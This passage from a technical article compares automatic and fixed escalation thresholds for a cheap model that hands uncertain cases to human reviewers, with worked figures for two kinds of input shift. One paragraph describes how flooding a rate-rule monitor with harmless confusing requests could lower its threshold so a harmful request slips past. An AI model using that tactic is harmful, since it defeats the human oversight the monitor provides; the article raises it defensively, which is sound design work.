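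The rate rule sends reviewers 100 cases before and after either shift, but missed errors double from 30 to 60. Because the rule holds the escalation rate constant, a manager or control chart tracking only that rate would not detect the shift. Under shift A, the rule lowers the threshold to 0.80 and does not escalate 300 cases that the cost rule would. Under shift B, it raises the threshold and halves the missed errors, but only because the overconfident scores had reduced escalations.

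The risk rule limits missed errors to 30 in both shifts, but it gives people more work. Under shift B it raises escalations from 200 to 600, and humans get 50% more cases than in validation. If the scores of the 800 kept cases had no relation to the errors, the rule would have to escalate 800 cases in total, and humans would get 200. A review team staffed for 100 cases would fall behind, as Waymo's did during the blackout, and its late or hurried answers would add errors that the rule doesn't count.

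The risk rule also lowers the threshold when missed errors are below its target. Under shift A, the fixed threshold misses only 15 errors, so the rule lowers it to about 0.86, where 30 are missed. This reduces the reviewers' workload but lets through twice as many errors as the approved threshold.

An operator can combine the rules by running the risk rule with a ceiling on escalations. Under shift B, with a ceiling of 500, the threshold would stop rising before missed errors fell to their target. No threshold would satisfy both limits, so the options would be to find more reviewers, accept more errors or take fewer cases.

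### A fixed threshold and approved changes

Many operators will do better to keep a certified threshold fixed and let people approve each change. An automatic rule responds only to the numbers, but the right response often depends on what caused them to change. After an X-ray upgrade in Aberdeen, each software version got its own threshold. A single self-adjusting threshold would have settled somewhere between the two, too low for one version and too high for the other. If the cause is a bug in the code that assembles the inputs, the operator should fix the bug and leave the threshold alone.

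A self-adjusting threshold is also easier to manipulate. Someone trying to get a harmful request past a monitor that uses the rate rule could first send hundreds of confusing but harmless ones. The system would escalate them, the threshold would fall, and the harmful request might then clear it. With a fixed threshold, the same requests would cause a surge of escalations that reviewers would notice.

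The risk rule is also impractical where correct answers arrive slowly. In breast screening, missed cancers can take years to appear, so the threshold would adjust to results from machines and software that the center had already replaced.

Automatic adjustment best suits systems with many cases, low-stakes errors and quick feedback, such as a budget-paced router. Even there, the operator should record the threshold and investigate when it moves, because a shift in inputs that would have changed the escalation rate now changes the threshold instead.

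A fixed threshold needs regular checks to remain trustworthy. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives an anytime-valid upper bound on selective risk, calculated from randomly chosen labeled cases. The threshold can stay until the bound rises above the target or another alarm sounds. A person then looks for the cause and certifies a new threshold on recent cases.

In the meantime, the system can become stricter without approval, as in Saeed and colleagues' design. Only a person should be able to make it more lenient. This rule gives reviewers more work during a false alarm, but the approved limit on errors never loosens automatically.

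Collecting labels quickly matters most under shift B. At the fixed threshold, the cheap model keeps 800 of every 1,000 cases. If people check every kept answer, collecting 500 labeled kept cases takes 625 incoming cases. With the usual 5% audit, it takes 12,500, and users receive about 1,500 wrong answers in the meantime. Operators should therefore plan to check every kept answer for a short time after an alarm and arrange reviewers in advance.

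After a shift, there may be no threshold that meets the risk target. In the shift B example, even the 400 highest-scored cases have a selective risk of 7.5%, so a threshold that keeps them can't meet a 5% target, and the operator may have to escalate everything until someone repairs the model. The cost rule would instead keep those 400 cases, because keeping one costs 0.75 on average and escalating it costs 1. Calibration data can't show whether the 5% target or the cost estimate better reflects the harm of an error, so the operator has to decide.
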